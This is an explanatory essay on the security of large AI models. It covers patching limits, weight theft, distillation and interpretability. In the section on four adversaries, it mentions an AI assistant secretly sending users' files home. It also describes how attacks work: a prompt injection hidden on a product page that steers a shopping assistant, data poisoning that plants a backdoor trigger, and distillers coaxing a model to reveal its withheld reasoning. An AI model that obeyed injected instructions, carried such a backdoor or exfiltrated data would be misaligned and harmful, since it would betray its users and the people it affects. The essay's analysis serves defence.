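# Why large AI models are hard to secure: opacity, training costs and the difficulty of knowing what to protect

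## How does securing an AI model differ from securing ordinary software?

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights determine how the model behaves. Securing a model means stopping people from stealing it, corrupting it or using it to do harm. Developers of ordinary programs have had the same worries for decades and have a well-practised routine for dealing with flaws. Much of that routine depends on a person having written the product and being able to find the faulty part. Neither condition holds for a model, because of the way developers make it.

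### How training produces weights

Training an AI model takes data, a training program and a great deal of computing power. Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful or private content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts. The remaining data set is far too large for anyone to read.

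The training program then sets up a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple processing units. Units in one layer pass signals to units in the next through connections whose strengths are called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. The program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It does this over billions or trillions of examples. No human has to mark the answers, because the text supplies them. Gary McGraw, a veteran of software security, described the procedure in an interview with Rik Farrow as learning to say B on seeing an A.

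This first stage, called pretraining, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to answer questions or decline them.

After pretraining, developers shape a model's behaviour through post-training, which needs less computing power and more human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the base model further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the training program rewards outputs that people prefer, or that pass a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and penalises the rest. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Post-training adjusts the same weights that pretraining set and does not add a separate list of rules, so when a model refuses to help with a weapon, there is no line reading "refuse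 requests about weapons" for an engineer to inspect.

A finished model reaches the public inside a larger system. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Such systems often include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run without the developer's filters, and alter. This choice matters a great deal for security because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

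### One bug in ordinary software

A bug in curl, a free tool and code library that a vast number of devices use to move data over the internet, is an example of a flaw in ordinary software. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding software flaws, reported it to the curl project on 11 August 2025. The bug concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store in a visitor's software. A site can mark a cookie as secure, which should stop an unencrypted page from replacing it. The project's public notice, curl's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), and its accompanying data file describe what went wrong. If an unencrypted page at the same address tried to set a cookie of the same name with a bare slash as its path, curl read past the end of a block of memory while comparing paths. The program might then crash, or it might wrongly let the page replace the secure cookie.

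Daniel Stenberg, who wrote the fix, describes how such a report is usually handled in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). The reporter sends a private message to a security team of seven, who first decide whether the problem is real, which it usually is not. If it is, the team and the reporter work out what triggers the bug and what harm it can do, grade its severity and draft a fix, partly to make sure they understand the problem. Unless the bug is severe, the fix then goes into the public code with no mention of security, so that the project's tests can run against it before the next release.

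The curl project repaired this flaw by changing the program's source code. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2025-9086*, an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, places the change in lib/cookie.c, the file that handles cookies. The project warned the makers of operating systems on 5 September and released version 8.16.0 together with the notice on 10 September, thirty days after the report. Ten days later the Linux system Fedora closed its own ticket, Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2025-9086 curl* (2025), with the fix in a package still numbered 8.11.1, because the change was small enough to copy into an older version.

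The last step is to check the update at installation. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) explains that vendors normally publish a cryptographic hash of an update. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, and if an attacker has tampered with the file, its fingerprint will not match the published one. Users of open-source programs can sometimes also rebuild the program from its published source code and compare the two copies bit by bit.

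CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. In the curl case, the policy was that an insecure page must not replace a secure cookie. Vulnerabilities can result from coding mistakes, configuration, design decisions or changes in a system's surroundings. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that stickers on stop signs became a way to attack image-recognition models only once cars began to drive themselves.

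A patch removes a vulnerability, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes an attack less likely or less harmful. The curl project offered its users both. They could remove the bug by upgrading or by patching their own copy, or they could protect themselves from it by not using unencrypted connections for cookies.

A system's attack surface is every point at which an attacker can influence the system or take something from it. For an AI system, it extends well beyond the model. Spring and colleagues include the sensors that collect data, the software that processes that data and the tools that monitor the running system. They also include the benchmark data that owners use to check performance, because an attacker who corrupted it could make a sound model appear to be failing and trick its owner into paying for needless training.

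### Where the routine stops working

Suppose the flaw is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak is no harder to report than the cookie bug, but it is harder to assess because people disagree about which unwanted outputs count as vulnerabilities.

Finding the fault is the first step with no clear equivalent for AI models. curl's maintainers could name the change that introduced their bug. For models, Spring and colleagues wrote, "we do not know what lines of code to change". Lohn and Hoffman explain that data shaped the model, so there is rarely a local programming error to correct. Without knowing where the fault is, developers can't fix it with a small edit. They can train the model a little further to try to remove the flaw, but Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) judge such light repairs unreliable in *Can Open Be Too Open?*.

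Repairs to an AI model are also harder to test. An edit to curl's cookie file could break something elsewhere in the program, but programmers can trace which parts use that file. Further training can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the flaw. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) warn that retraining a model for security may make it worse at ordinary, harmless tasks, and that the training data and training method interact in ways that are hard to predict before training ends.

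A fix is arguably easier to deliver for a model that runs on its developer's own servers than for curl, because the developer can switch to the new version without waiting for anyone to install it. For open-weight models, Zingg and colleagues find no established channel for delivering fixes. People who run a downloaded model offline may never hear of a fix, and it may be incompatible with copies that users have fine-tuned. Lohn and Hoffman saw a related difficulty in models that adapt to each user, such as a phone's face recognition. A flaw may exist in one person's copy but not in another's, so a security team may not be able to find the affected copies by looking up the version, as it can with curl.

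Some users of a flawed model may also not want the update. Installing the curl patch protects the user's own cookies, but someone who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack on other people has every reason to keep the flawed version, and the victims are no safer when everyone else updates. Even a perfect patch would therefore not protect against this kind of flaw the way patches do in ordinary software, at least where the model's weights are public.

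A user installing a model can check a hash to confirm that the file of weights is the one the developer published, but the hash can't confirm that those weights came from the data and training program the developer described. To check that, the user would have to repeat the training at great expense, and would still almost certainly get different weights, because large training runs do not give identical results twice. Zingg and colleagues report that researchers have verified the training of small models, with around a billion weights, but that the method does not yet work for the largest ones.

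### Four attackers

How much this matters depends on who is attacking and what they can access. Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries, each with a counterpart in ordinary software.

- A person who only supplies inputs has no access to the model's development and works through whatever the model reads. The attacker may be the user, as in a jailbreak, or may target someone else's use of the model. A shop could hide instructions on a product page that cause an AI shopping assistant to buy the more expensive item. This is prompt injection: instructions in material that a model processes, which it follows against its user's interest. The software counterpart is a malicious user.
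- An outsider who plants data or altered weights also stands outside the company but gets at the model's ingredients or its copies. Such a person might post text on a forum in the hope that a developer will collect it for training, so that the resulting model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. Planting the text is data poisoning, and the hidden behaviour is a backdoor. Another route is to doctor a published model and offer it on a website that imitates the real one. In software, this is a supply-chain attack.
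- A malicious insider works for the developer and has to get past its reviews and audits. An engineer might slip examples into the post-training data so that the model more often writes insecure code.
- A malicious developer controls everything and wants to release a model that passes inspection while working against its users. It might build an assistant that quietly sends private files home. The counterpart is a dishonest software vendor.

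The paper argues that publishing a program's source code can help against all four kinds of attacker, whereas publishing everything about a model does not. Its list leaves out attackers who break in to steal the weights, which is reasonable in a paper about models whose developers give the weights away. Lohn and Hoffman include theft of a model or its training data among the attacks to expect, and such theft may be the most expensive attack for a company that keeps its weights private.

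### Who made the case, and when

The claim that AI models don't fit the normal routine for handling software flaws came from people whose job was to run that routine. In October 2020 Spring and colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, presented a thought experiment that they posted online early in 2021. They asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, the catalogue numbers (such as CVE-2025-9086) that security teams use to track software flaws. Their test case was a weakness of image classifiers and similar models that lets an attacker who controls the input make the model give the wrong answer. The standard severity formula gave the weakness 10.0, the maximum, and they suspected that the formula was at fault. The written rules seemed to call for a CVE number. Several CERT/CC analysts would still have preferred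 to file the problem as a general type of weakness, in part because many organisations have a policy of promptly fixing anything with a CVE number, and nobody knew how to fix this.

Writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in March 2022, Lohn and Hoffman advised security teams to expect slow and imperfect fixes and to think about mitigation before patches. They also cautioned that published attacks on machine learning were brittle and often assumed access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Musser and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their summary of a July 2022 workshop. They expected companies to keep running systems with known vulnerabilities, and noted that attacks had so far occurred mostly in research settings. All of these discussions took place before ChatGPT appeared, and much of their evidence concerned image recognition,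 so they establish less about today's language models than their conclusions might suggest.

In January 2024, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group that McGraw co-founded, published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*. It lists 81 risks, compared with 78 in the group's 2020 study of machine learning in general. Of the 81, 23 are in what McGraw calls the black-box foundation model, which a few rich companies build and everyone else builds upon. These figures count the risks that four authors catalogued and do not measure how often anything goes wrong. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), published the same week, the head of a security company said that attackers had far easier methods, such as impersonating someone to deceive a firm's engineers.

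BIML's black box is opaque for two reasons. The first is that companies keep secret how they build their models, which is why McGraw wanted regulators to demand something like the list of ingredients on a can of food. The second is that even with the theory and the code, McGraw told Farrow, "we still don't know how they do what they do". The October 2026 paper by Zingg and colleagues, all at ETH Zurich, in effect isolates the second reason. It considers models whose developers have published the weights, the data and the whole training process, which removes the secrecy, and finds that most of the difficulty remains.

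Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Defenders of a model cannot say exactly which assets and behaviours they have to protect.
2. Nobody can find a model's flaws by reading its weights.
3. Tests reach only a sliver of the inputs that a model may meet, so a clean result does not show that the model is secure.
4. An attacker can corrupt a model by changing a very small part of what goes into it.
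5. Light repairs do not reliably remove a flaw.
6. The thorough repair is retraining, which here means training again from scratch, and it costs a great deal and may not remove the flaw either.
7. Defenders therefore have to rely on mitigations around a model that they cannot repair.

These steps depend on one another to different degrees. If a light repair worked, the cost of retraining would hardly matter. If developers train new models every few months for commercial reasons, they have already decided to pay much of that cost. And if the mitigations in step 7 are good enough, the practical danger could be modest even if all the earlier steps are true.

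## What is there to protect?

Security teams usually start by listing what an attacker might want. For curl, the list is short. It covers the safety of the people who run the program and the data it handles for them, but not the source code, which the project gives away. A company that keeps a large model private has far more to lose, and it can't finish the list. It knows that it owns a file of weights, but it doesn't know every passage of training data the model can recite or everything the model can do, and it has no full statement of how the model ought to behave.

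| Asset | What a loss looks like | Can the owner undo it? | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone copies the file and runs the model without filters or monitoring | No, once copies are out of reach | The developer, and anyone the thief uses the model against |
| Training methods and other research secrets | An engineer joins a rival, or a design document leaks | No, though a secret loses value as others work it out | Mainly the developer |
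| Training data | An intruder copies the data set, or the model recites parts of it | Partly: the developer can block future recitals | Authors, people named in the data, and the developer if they sue |
| Customer data | Strangers read conversations, documents or passwords | Rarely: customers can change a password but not a disclosure | Customers and the people they wrote about |
| Abilities, as outputs reveal them | A rival trains its own model on the answers | No: the developer can only slow further copying | The developer, and victims of a copy that lacks safeguards |
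| Correct behaviour | The model helps with a crime or follows planted instructions | The developer can change the system, but harm already done remains | Often people who have never used the model |

### The weights

The weights are the easiest asset to name. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how to protect them from theft, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It puts weights first because a thief who has them can skip the work of building the model. Building a top model takes enormous computing power, a huge data set and many technical tricks; training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the finished weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running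 a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is the arrangement of the network, which engineers fix before training starts, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

Such a loss is permanent. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

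RAND researchers identified 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights. They included a route if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The routes fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. One category covers running unauthorised code, through either a flaw that the victim has neglected to patch or one that has no patch yet. Another covers the misuse of existing credentials. Neither requires any knowledge of machine learning. An intruder who has an engineer's password can copy a file of weights as easily as any other file of that size.

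The report also grades defences by the attacker they could probably stop. A company at security level 1 can fend off amateurs, and one at level 2 can fend off professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 the operations those states care about most. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls the benchmarks for these levels preliminary.

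Companies don't publish their own security levels. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were just finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few attempting parts of level 4. This is one person's estimate and hard to check, but if it is roughly right, a state that badly wanted the weights of a leading model could probably have obtained them.

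### Why some security people don't despair

That prospect has persuaded some people that guarding models against states is hopeless, or would slow research too much to be worth trying. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, concedes much of their argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they have money. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Developers were then at most a few months ahead of their closest competitors, so a company would lose if it halved its research speed for the sake of security or annoyed its researchers into leaving.

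Brundage proposes a narrower goal. A company can't protect everything it knows, but it might be able to protect the weights of its most capable models.

The size of the weights file makes it harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, and engineers can limit how fast data leaves a building. If a data centre let out only ten gigabytes a day, to take an invented figure, a thief would need two hundred days to remove a two-terabyte file, and someone should notice in that time. Access can also be restricted because hardly anyone needs to read the file. Customers and nearly all of the developer's own researchers need only the model's answers. Brundage therefore imagines a sort of vault, with inspected cables that carry only approved kinds of traffic and a rule that several people must approve any transfer of weights out of it.

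To show that such security is possible, Brundage points to nuclear weapons and to the private keys behind secure internet connections. The most important of these keys could each be worth billions of dollars if stolen, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while much of the world relies on them every day. Securing a model is somewhat harder than this comparison suggests, because a key is a tiny file that its owner can lock away for most of the year, whereas a commercial model has to sit in the memory of many chips and answer customers around the clock. RAND lists this need for constant availability among the things that make models hard to isolate. Brundage also concedes that the most promising hardware protection, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, did not yet work at the scale of large models, and wants governments to help pay for the research.

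The argument about size holds despite these objections, because it requires only that stealing a model cost more than building one, not perfect security. But it doesn't apply to small assets.

### Research secrets

Training methods are easy to leak because they can be described briefly. Someone who knows which data mixture worked, or which promising idea failed, can remember it and pass it on in a sentence or two. RAND makes the same point about architecture, which many more people need to know in detail than need to copy the weights. Companies can split knowledge between teams so that no one employee has all of it, but then fewer people can help with any given problem.

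These secrets are valuable because a competitor who learns them can skip much of the search for what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that this search took up most of the research computing budget at three companies. Brundage would still leave many of the secrets unprotected, because they are useful only to someone with the chips to exploit them and other people tend to discover them anyway. On this view, a developer should protect a few methods for a limited time and spend heavily on securing the weights. That seems sensible, provided that the weights are the only way to get at what a model can do.

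### Copying a model through its answers

They aren't. A rival can acquire many of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers do this all the time with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor does it without permission, roughly as follows:

1. The competitor gets access. Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China, so Chinese buyers go through proxy services, which spread requests over large numbers of fake accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes.
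2. Its engineers write prompts aimed at one valuable ability, such as programming, and produce tens of thousands of variations.
3. They save the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, since a worked solution contains more to learn from than a bare result.
4. They fine-tune their own model on the pairs of prompts and answers. They can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

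A competitor can copy some of a model's capabilities without breaking into any system, by training its own model on the first model's outputs, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

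A single request of this kind looks harmless. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, which thousands of honest customers might also want. The campaigns were revealed by near-identical prompts arriving from hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The developer therefore has to recognise the theft from the pattern across many requests.

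The limit on outgoing data doesn't help here either. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained a thousand words, all the text would come to about 80 gigabytes, or 4% of a two-terabyte file of weights. The valuable part of that text was the answers, which Anthropic's own servers sent out.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), published seven months later, describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July, more than nine times the total for all three companies in the first disclosure. Alibaba's operation peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day.

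Much of the effort went into extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic had tried to withhold the full reasoning by sending customers a coded reference instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Another developer sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, and it built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

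Distillation is probably less harmful than losing the weights in most cases, because it normally yields an imperfect copy. Spring and colleagues do mention special cases in which an attacker can reconstruct a model exactly by asking it carefully chosen questions. Brundage thought that people overstated the effect of distillation, and noted that DeepSeek's R1 model still trailed OpenAI's best models even if DeepSeek had copied from them. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn and Hoffman's paper, was more pessimistic. It said that a developer could lose its investment or its lead even if the copy was inexact, and that limiting how much each customer may ask is a weak defence because a copier needs relatively few outputs.

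Evidence on how much the copiers gained is thin. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such gains in company accounts. A copier should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its research computing for final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai, another company accused of distillation, doesn't, so the accounts do little to settle how much copying helped.

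In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six companies, including MiniMax, and said distillation was the core of those companies' strategy, pursued with the likely awareness of the Chinese government. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But the disclosures give specific methods and dates, and the agencies also list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among the targets. It seems well established that copying happened on a large scale, but it's unclear how much of the Chinese models' quality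 it explains.

Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training, and it can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. It reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable because the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Restricting access in this way is the most reliable defence, but it means giving up most customers.

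The agencies also suggest quietly degrading the answers given to suspected copiers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer pays for bad answers without being told why.

None of these measures applies to conversations that someone else has already saved, because a copier can buy those without contacting the model's developer. Lawfare describes a busy grey market in which Chinese students, professors, programmers and hobbyists buy access to Claude at 70 to 90% below the official price. Some of the proxy services also save and sell their customers' conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company.

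The damage also extends beyond the developer's profits. Anthropic says Claude's training to refuse dangerous requests does not carry over to a distilled copy, so whoever runs the copy may have Claude's abilities without the refusals.

### Other people's data

Training data is an unusual asset because developers often don't own it. They scrape much of it from public websites or buy it from companies that also sell to others. But some of it is private, copyrighted or expensive to produce. The data can leak if an intruder copies it from the developer's servers or if the model reproduces it in its output.

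Memorising a passage that appears many times in its training data helps a model predict the next word. The weights contain no index of what the model has memorised. To find out whether it has memorised a particular text, someone has to give it the beginning, let it continue and compare the result with the original. That test works only for texts the tester already has or can find.

Books are good material for testing what a model has memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that the models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. A follow-up from January 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial models protected by filters. It extracted nearly all of the same novel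 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1. Because results vary between books and between models, a reassuring result for one book gives a developer little evidence about another, and even less about somebody's medical history on a forgotten web page.

Developers can remove sensitive material from the training data or train the model in ways that make recitation less likely. Zingg and colleagues call these methods imperfect and say it is unclear whether a court would consider them sufficient. They add that developers who publish their training data take on more legal risk than those who hide it, because anyone can search a public data set for their own work. Legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less data. This is bad for security because people who might be harmed by recitation cannot check whether they are exposed.

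The people harmed are mostly authors and private individuals, but the developer also bears some of the loss when they sue. Anthropic settled with a group of authors for $1.5 billion (Fortune, 2026). That case concerned pirated copies of books that the company had acquired, not passages that its model reproduced, but it gives an idea of the sums involved. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that companies complaining that rivals trained on their outputs are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

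Customer data is a more familiar asset, and ordinary security practice covers a lot of it. But people now tell chatbots a great deal, and they don't always know which company receives it. Anthropic's September report describes how Moonshot silently passed requests from customers of its Kimi model to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in ten days. Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working passwords from several large companies this way. DeepSeek did much the same, and the material it forwarded included working credentials for a Russian government database.

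Those customers could not have listed Anthropic among the companies that held their data. The episode also shows how exposed such data is, since Anthropic never asked for it but could see enough of the conversations to describe their contents.

### Correct behaviour

A developer also wants its model to behave properly, which is harder to protect because nobody has fully written down what proper behaviour is. The security policy that curl's cookie bug violated fits in one sentence. A general-purpose model accepts any text, and whether an answer is acceptable often depends on information the text doesn't contain. For example, a toxicology student and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words. Developers publish principles for their models, but these leave many cases to judgement.

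Musser and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a pair of sunglasses. Researchers who study attacks on image recognition look for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that the model gets them wrong. Sunglasses also alter the input and may defeat a face-recognition system, whether the wearer is hiding from the police or walking home on a bright day. If every change that fools the system counts as an attack, the person walking home is an attacker too. A definition limited to deliberate changes would require the defender to know what the wearer intends, which the camera doesn't record. Several participants in the workshop behind the paper thought that such failures had more in common with algorithmic bias, where people also argue about what the right output would have been, than with software bugs.

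Spring and colleagues point out that the CVE programme, the official catalogue of software flaws, deliberately has no strict definition of a vulnerability. If a product's owner considers something a vulnerability, the programme must treat it as one. If the organisation that assigns the CVE number decides that a problem violates the product's security policy, the problem should count. Anything else with a negative impact may count. Under these rules, a model's developer largely decides what counts as a vulnerability, because the developer writes the security policy.

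Bug bounties show how developers have used that freedom. These are schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and their rules have to say which flaws qualify. Four large developers drew the line in different places:

- OpenAI's original scheme, from April 2023, excluded jailbreaks and other complaints about the content of answers, on the ground that these were not discrete bugs that somebody could fix directly. In July 2025 the company nevertheless offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that would get past all the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent.
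- Google opened a scheme for its AI products in October 2025. It too turned away jailbreaks and objectionable answers, which it wanted users to report through the products themselves, but it paid for attacks that made an assistant take unauthorised actions or leak someone's private data.
- Microsoft's rules for its Copilot assistant excluded prompt injections that affected nobody except the attacker.
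- Anthropic began paying up to $15,000 in August 2024 for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden topics.

One company could therefore pay a researcher thousands of dollars for the same jailbreak that another turns down. The exclusions seem to depend less on how much harm a flaw could do than on whether an engineer can close the report and whether the attack hurt another customer. A leak of someone's email meets both criteria, while a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon may meet neither, even though it could do far more harm.

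### Victims who never touched the model

The second of those questions works well for ordinary software because the person who runs a flawed program is usually the person it endangers. The same is true of prompt injection. But the victim of a jailbreak might be a company whose network the user breaks into with the model's help, or a stranger shown in a fake photograph. Neither has a contract with the developer or any say in which version the attacker runs. As with pollution from a factory, the party that could prevent the harm is not the one that suffers it.

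A developer that runs the model on its own servers can install a fix on the victim's behalf, and has reason to because it could face lawsuits or damage to its reputation. When someone runs a private copy, whether downloaded, stolen or distilled, only the person running it can install the fix, and they have little reason to.

Third parties can also be harmed without any malice from the user. Musser and colleagues had in mind people whom a model judges for a loan, a job or medical care, and who may not know a model is involved. Most of the workshop's participants supported at least telling them. Many also wanted developers to disclose the trade-offs they had made, such as between security and accuracy, so that someone harmed by a decision could challenge it. Few wanted companies to publish every vulnerability.

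The law helps outsiders only in some cases. The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, often depends on whether an attacker gained access without authorisation, and many attacks on models don't require that. For example, a paying customer who gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse already has authorised access. Musser and colleagues still advised against a new law, because they thought other laws probably already covered malicious attacks and feared that a ban on "AI hacking" would also outlaw harmless conduct.

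### Abilities that come to light late

A list of assets also goes out of date, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Developers pretrain a model to predict text, and nobody specifies in advance which skills it should learn in the process.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved about 18% of them. When they added "Let's think step by step" before each answer, it solved about 79%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model already had the ability, and OpenAI had been selling access to it without knowing how strong it was.

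Better arithmetic did no harm, but tests could miss a model's skill at breaking into computers in the same way. By the time that skill is discovered, the developer may have relied on those tests and guarded the weights only lightly, or published them. RAND suggests that developers could apply strong protection by default to any potentially risky model they have not yet assessed. This is prudent but expensive, because the developer must pay for security before knowing whether the model is dangerous, just when it most wants its researchers to work freely with it.

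Distillation makes the problem worse. Anthropic found in experiments that a copy trained on a leading model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those answers hardly mention either subject, because general reasoning carries over from one field to another. A developer that studies its logs after a campaign can see which questions the copier asked but can't tell from them everything the copier's model learned.

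An unchanged model can also need new protection later because its surroundings or uses change. Stickers on stop signs, for example, became a threat once self-driving cars were on the road. Similarly, a model that can only write text poses different security risks once a customer connects it to a bank account.

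## Can anyone read a model's weights and find its flaws?

Developers discover some of a model's abilities and flaws late because they can't find them by reading its weights. Researchers can now interpret parts of what happens inside a model while it runs, and in a few cases this has led them to real flaws, but they can't yet interpret enough to rule out others.

### Secrecy, and what remains without it

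Companies keep their decisions about risk secret, as well as how they build their models. McGraw complained in Duo's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'* that the owners of large models don't disclose these decisions and just say "Here's the box". A customer therefore can't tell which problems the developer found and accepted. Any company could end this kind of opacity by publishing what it knows.

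Zingg and colleagues list 13 models or model families whose makers released the weights, the training process and all or most of the data, including OLMo from the American institute Ai2 and Switzerland's Apertus. Users can search the data for questions from a well-known test to check whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. They can review the scripts that load the model, which on public sharing sites have sometimes contained malicious code. They also know that the model they tested is the one they are running, whereas a company could quietly change a model on its own servers. Even these releases usually leave part of the model's origins hidden, because developers often generate some of the training data with someone else's closed model, whose traits the new model can pick up.

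None of this makes the weights readable. McGraw told Farrow that even labelling all the data would not explain how the model works inside. Regulators can't order a company to hand over an explanation it doesn't have.

Philosophers call this epistemic opacity. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) defines a process as opaque to the person responsible for a decision if that person can't follow the steps from input to output in time to act on them. Much else is opaque by that definition, including the advice of human experts, as Schliesser agreed when a reader raised the point. Banks hire cashiers without understanding their brains, and manage the risk by checking references, limiting what each cashier can do and auditing the till. That is a reason to put controls around a model, but such controls don't locate flaws inside it. A model's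 flaw is also more widespread than a dishonest cashier at one branch, because every copy of the model has it.

### Following one answer through a network

A reviewer who suspects a bug in curl's cookie code can open the file, find the branch that runs when a page sets a cookie with a bare slash as its path, and follow it to the comparison that reads past the end of its buffer. The reviewer can use the variable names to understand what each variable is for, and can work out which inputs reach that branch.

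Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model explained how to pick a lock when it should have refused. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The weights turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. The researcher could have all these numbers and repeat every multiplication without learning why the model answered, because a single multiplication has no meaning of its own. One unit, or position in the list, might respond to legal language, Korean text and a certain kind of punctuation. The idea of a lock might be spread over hundreds of units, each of which also helps to represent other things.

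A common explanation is that a network has far more concepts to represent than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces the idea of concepts spread over many units to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton. Researchers in this field try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Early results were encouraging. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who examined small language networks by hand found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

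For larger models, researchers mostly stopped looking at single units and began to use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers name a feature by looking at which texts activate it, for example "security bypass". By mid-2024 they could do this for models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues list several known faults of the method, including features that never become active, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The last fault complicates security work because two auditors could apply the same method to the same model and get different lists of features.

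Naming a pattern also falls well short of explaining it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, requires an explanation to identify particular components, show how they fit together into a circuit, and correctly predict how editing them changes the model's behaviour. Curl's fix easily meets the equivalent standard. Few explanations of modern language models come close, because the relevant quantities may be scattered across many layers and many positions in the text.

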